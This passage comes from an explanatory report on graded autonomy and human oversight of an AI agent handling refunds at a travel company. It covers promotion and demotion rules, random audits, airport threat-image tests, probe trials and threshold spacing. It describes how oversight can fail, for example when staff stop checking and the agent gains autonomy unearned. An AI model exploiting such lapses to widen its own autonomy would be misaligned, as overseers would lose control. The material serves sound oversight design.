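If the company can only switch the agent on or off, one expensive mistake can take all 2,000 requests away from it. Under graded autonomy, the company sets the agent's freedom separately for each kind of task and changes it one step at a time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which routine software updates run without human review, while changes to the login system need an approved plan. The travel company could let the agent pay small refunds by itself and require approval for large ones. After a costly mistake with a large refund, the agent would still pay small refunds by itself.

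Deciding when the agent should gain autonomy is harder. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent start by observing, then write drafts for review, then act with approval, and finally act alone. To move up from drafting, it needs both a person's authorisation and a low, falling rate of human corrections. It moves down automatically if the correction rate gets too high.

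But staff also make few corrections when they have stopped checking. An agent could then gain autonomy because people trust it too much, which would be positive feedback. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend test items, but they have not tried the promotion rule with people. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposal for energy systems, adds that evidence for promotion should come from rare and difficult conditions rather than from many uneventful hours.

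Demoting an agent can also go wrong. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running computer networks in which frequent overrides trigger a review and possibly a loss of autonomy. If staff override correct actions because they distrust the agent, their distrust would block those actions and then, under such a rule, also count against the agent.

If customers take four weeks to complain about wrong refunds, auditing refunds the next day would greatly shorten the delay before staff learn of errors. But a hurried audit may itself be wrong, and staff may react more strongly to a fresh mistake than to an old one.

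Checking also has to be easy enough that people do it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking must take less effort than accepting work uncritically, and that telling reviewers to be more careful is no substitute. It concedes that nearly all of its evidence about oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

When staff take back a type of request from the agent, the agent could keep drafting answers that nobody acts on, for comparison with the staff's decisions. This costs about as much as using the agent, and a difference between the two doesn't show which was right. The choice experiment described earlier suggests that the comparison may also not fully restore reliance. *A-CPES* also proposes regular drills without the agent to test whether staff can still take over.

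Random checks continue to provide evidence of the agent's errors when trust is high. Checking 100 of the 2,000 actions each week, at six minutes apiece, would take auditors ten hours. With an error rate of 5%, they would find about five errors even if staff accepted every action. Auditors have to choose the actions at random because checking only suspicious-looking ones would overstate the error rate and miss errors that look plausible.

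The company needs much larger samples before it can safely stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* estimates that showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q checks with no errors. For a limit of 1%, that means about 300 checks. The paper's model of checking also suggests that it is safer to underestimate the agent's reliability than to overestimate it. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a person who believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes.

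A new model version can make past experience misleading. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for software agents, would automatically reduce an agent's autonomy if an upgrade made it do worse on repeated tests. A notice to staff should likewise report how the new version handled the company's old requests, because people who hear only that the model is new can't tell whether to trust it more or less.

### Test items and the evidence from airports

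Airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting stored images of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system then immediately notifies the screener that the image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise get little feedback because real threats are so rare.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a test image to 2.9% of bags. To find out whether the tests measured real skill, they compared screeners' results on the images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose detection rate on test images was one standard deviation higher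 had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

The measure needs a lot of data. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. That is enough for a first impression, but a reliability of 0.9 took 481 images on average. The tests also became less informative as detection rates approached their maximum. Screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

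At the travel company, if test items made up 3% of the work, each employee would see only one or two a week. One employee would take about 67 weeks to see 100 of them, which is far too long to reveal a cycle that lasts a few weeks. All 40 employees together would see 60 test items a week. If they caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that weekly rate would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The company could therefore detect a large swing across the whole group, but not swings that employees went through at different times.

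The airport data show that test items can measure attention, but not whether they improve it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This could be a growing problem for people who review agents, because errors become rarer as agents improve.

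Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one experiment, adding test trials that always contained a target raised the detection rate in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. But in another, the benefit did not extend to a target that never appeared in the test trials. If the travel company planted only excessive refunds, staff might get better at noticing those but still miss refunds paid to the wrong person.

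Becker and colleagues also mention research in which airports with test images detected more threats than airports without them. Neither the airport studies nor the laboratory experiments measured trust in an AI agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust cycles. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes planting test items in the same way for people who approve agents' actions. A company that tries this must ensure that an accepted test item is never carried out. It should also reveal each test immediately, or staff will count planted errors against the agent and trust it less than they should.

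### How far apart to set the thresholds

A company that uses fixed rules for autonomy must decide how far apart to set the thresholds for withdrawing and restoring it. Suppose the travel company lets the agent handle small refunds alone, which is worthwhile at an error rate of 5% but not at 8%. Auditors check 100 random actions a week. While autonomy is withdrawn, they check the answers the agent drafts in parallel. The table compares two rules, using the probability of finding each number of errors in 100 actions.

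| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw autonomy after a week with | 7 or more errors | 10 or more errors |
| Restore it after a week with | 6 or fewer errors | 3 or fewer errors |
| Needless withdrawals a year at a 5% error rate | about 9 | about 1 |
| Average time to withdraw autonomy after a rise to 8% | 1.4 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| Average time to restore it after a return to 5% | 1.3 weeks | 3.9 weeks |

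With the narrow gap, the agent would lose and regain its autonomy about nine times a year by chance. Managers could easily mistake this for a trust cycle, although neither the agent nor anyone's trust had changed. The wide gap nearly eliminates the switching but leaves a worsened agent in charge for about two weeks longer. If the agent handled 2,000 small refunds a week, the delay would lead to about 130 more wrong actions than at the old error rate. The wide gap also keeps a repaired agent out of use for longer.

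If the agent stays at 8%, the wide rule is also less likely to restore its autonomy by mistake. The probability is less than 4% each week, compared with 30% for the narrow rule.

*HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, promotes an AI system only after three to eight successful work cycles. It demotes the system immediately after a critical error, or after two consecutive cycles with too many errors. At the travel company, requiring two consecutive weeks with seven or more errors would extend the average time to a needless withdrawal from 4.3 to 22.5 weeks, but noticing a rise in the error rate to 8% would take 3.5 weeks instead of 1.4.

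The company should test each of these remedies by introducing it in some randomly chosen teams before others. Managers tend to act when overrides peak, and overrides would often fall from a peak anyway, so the company needs to compare these teams with those still waiting to tell whether the remedy made the swings smaller.
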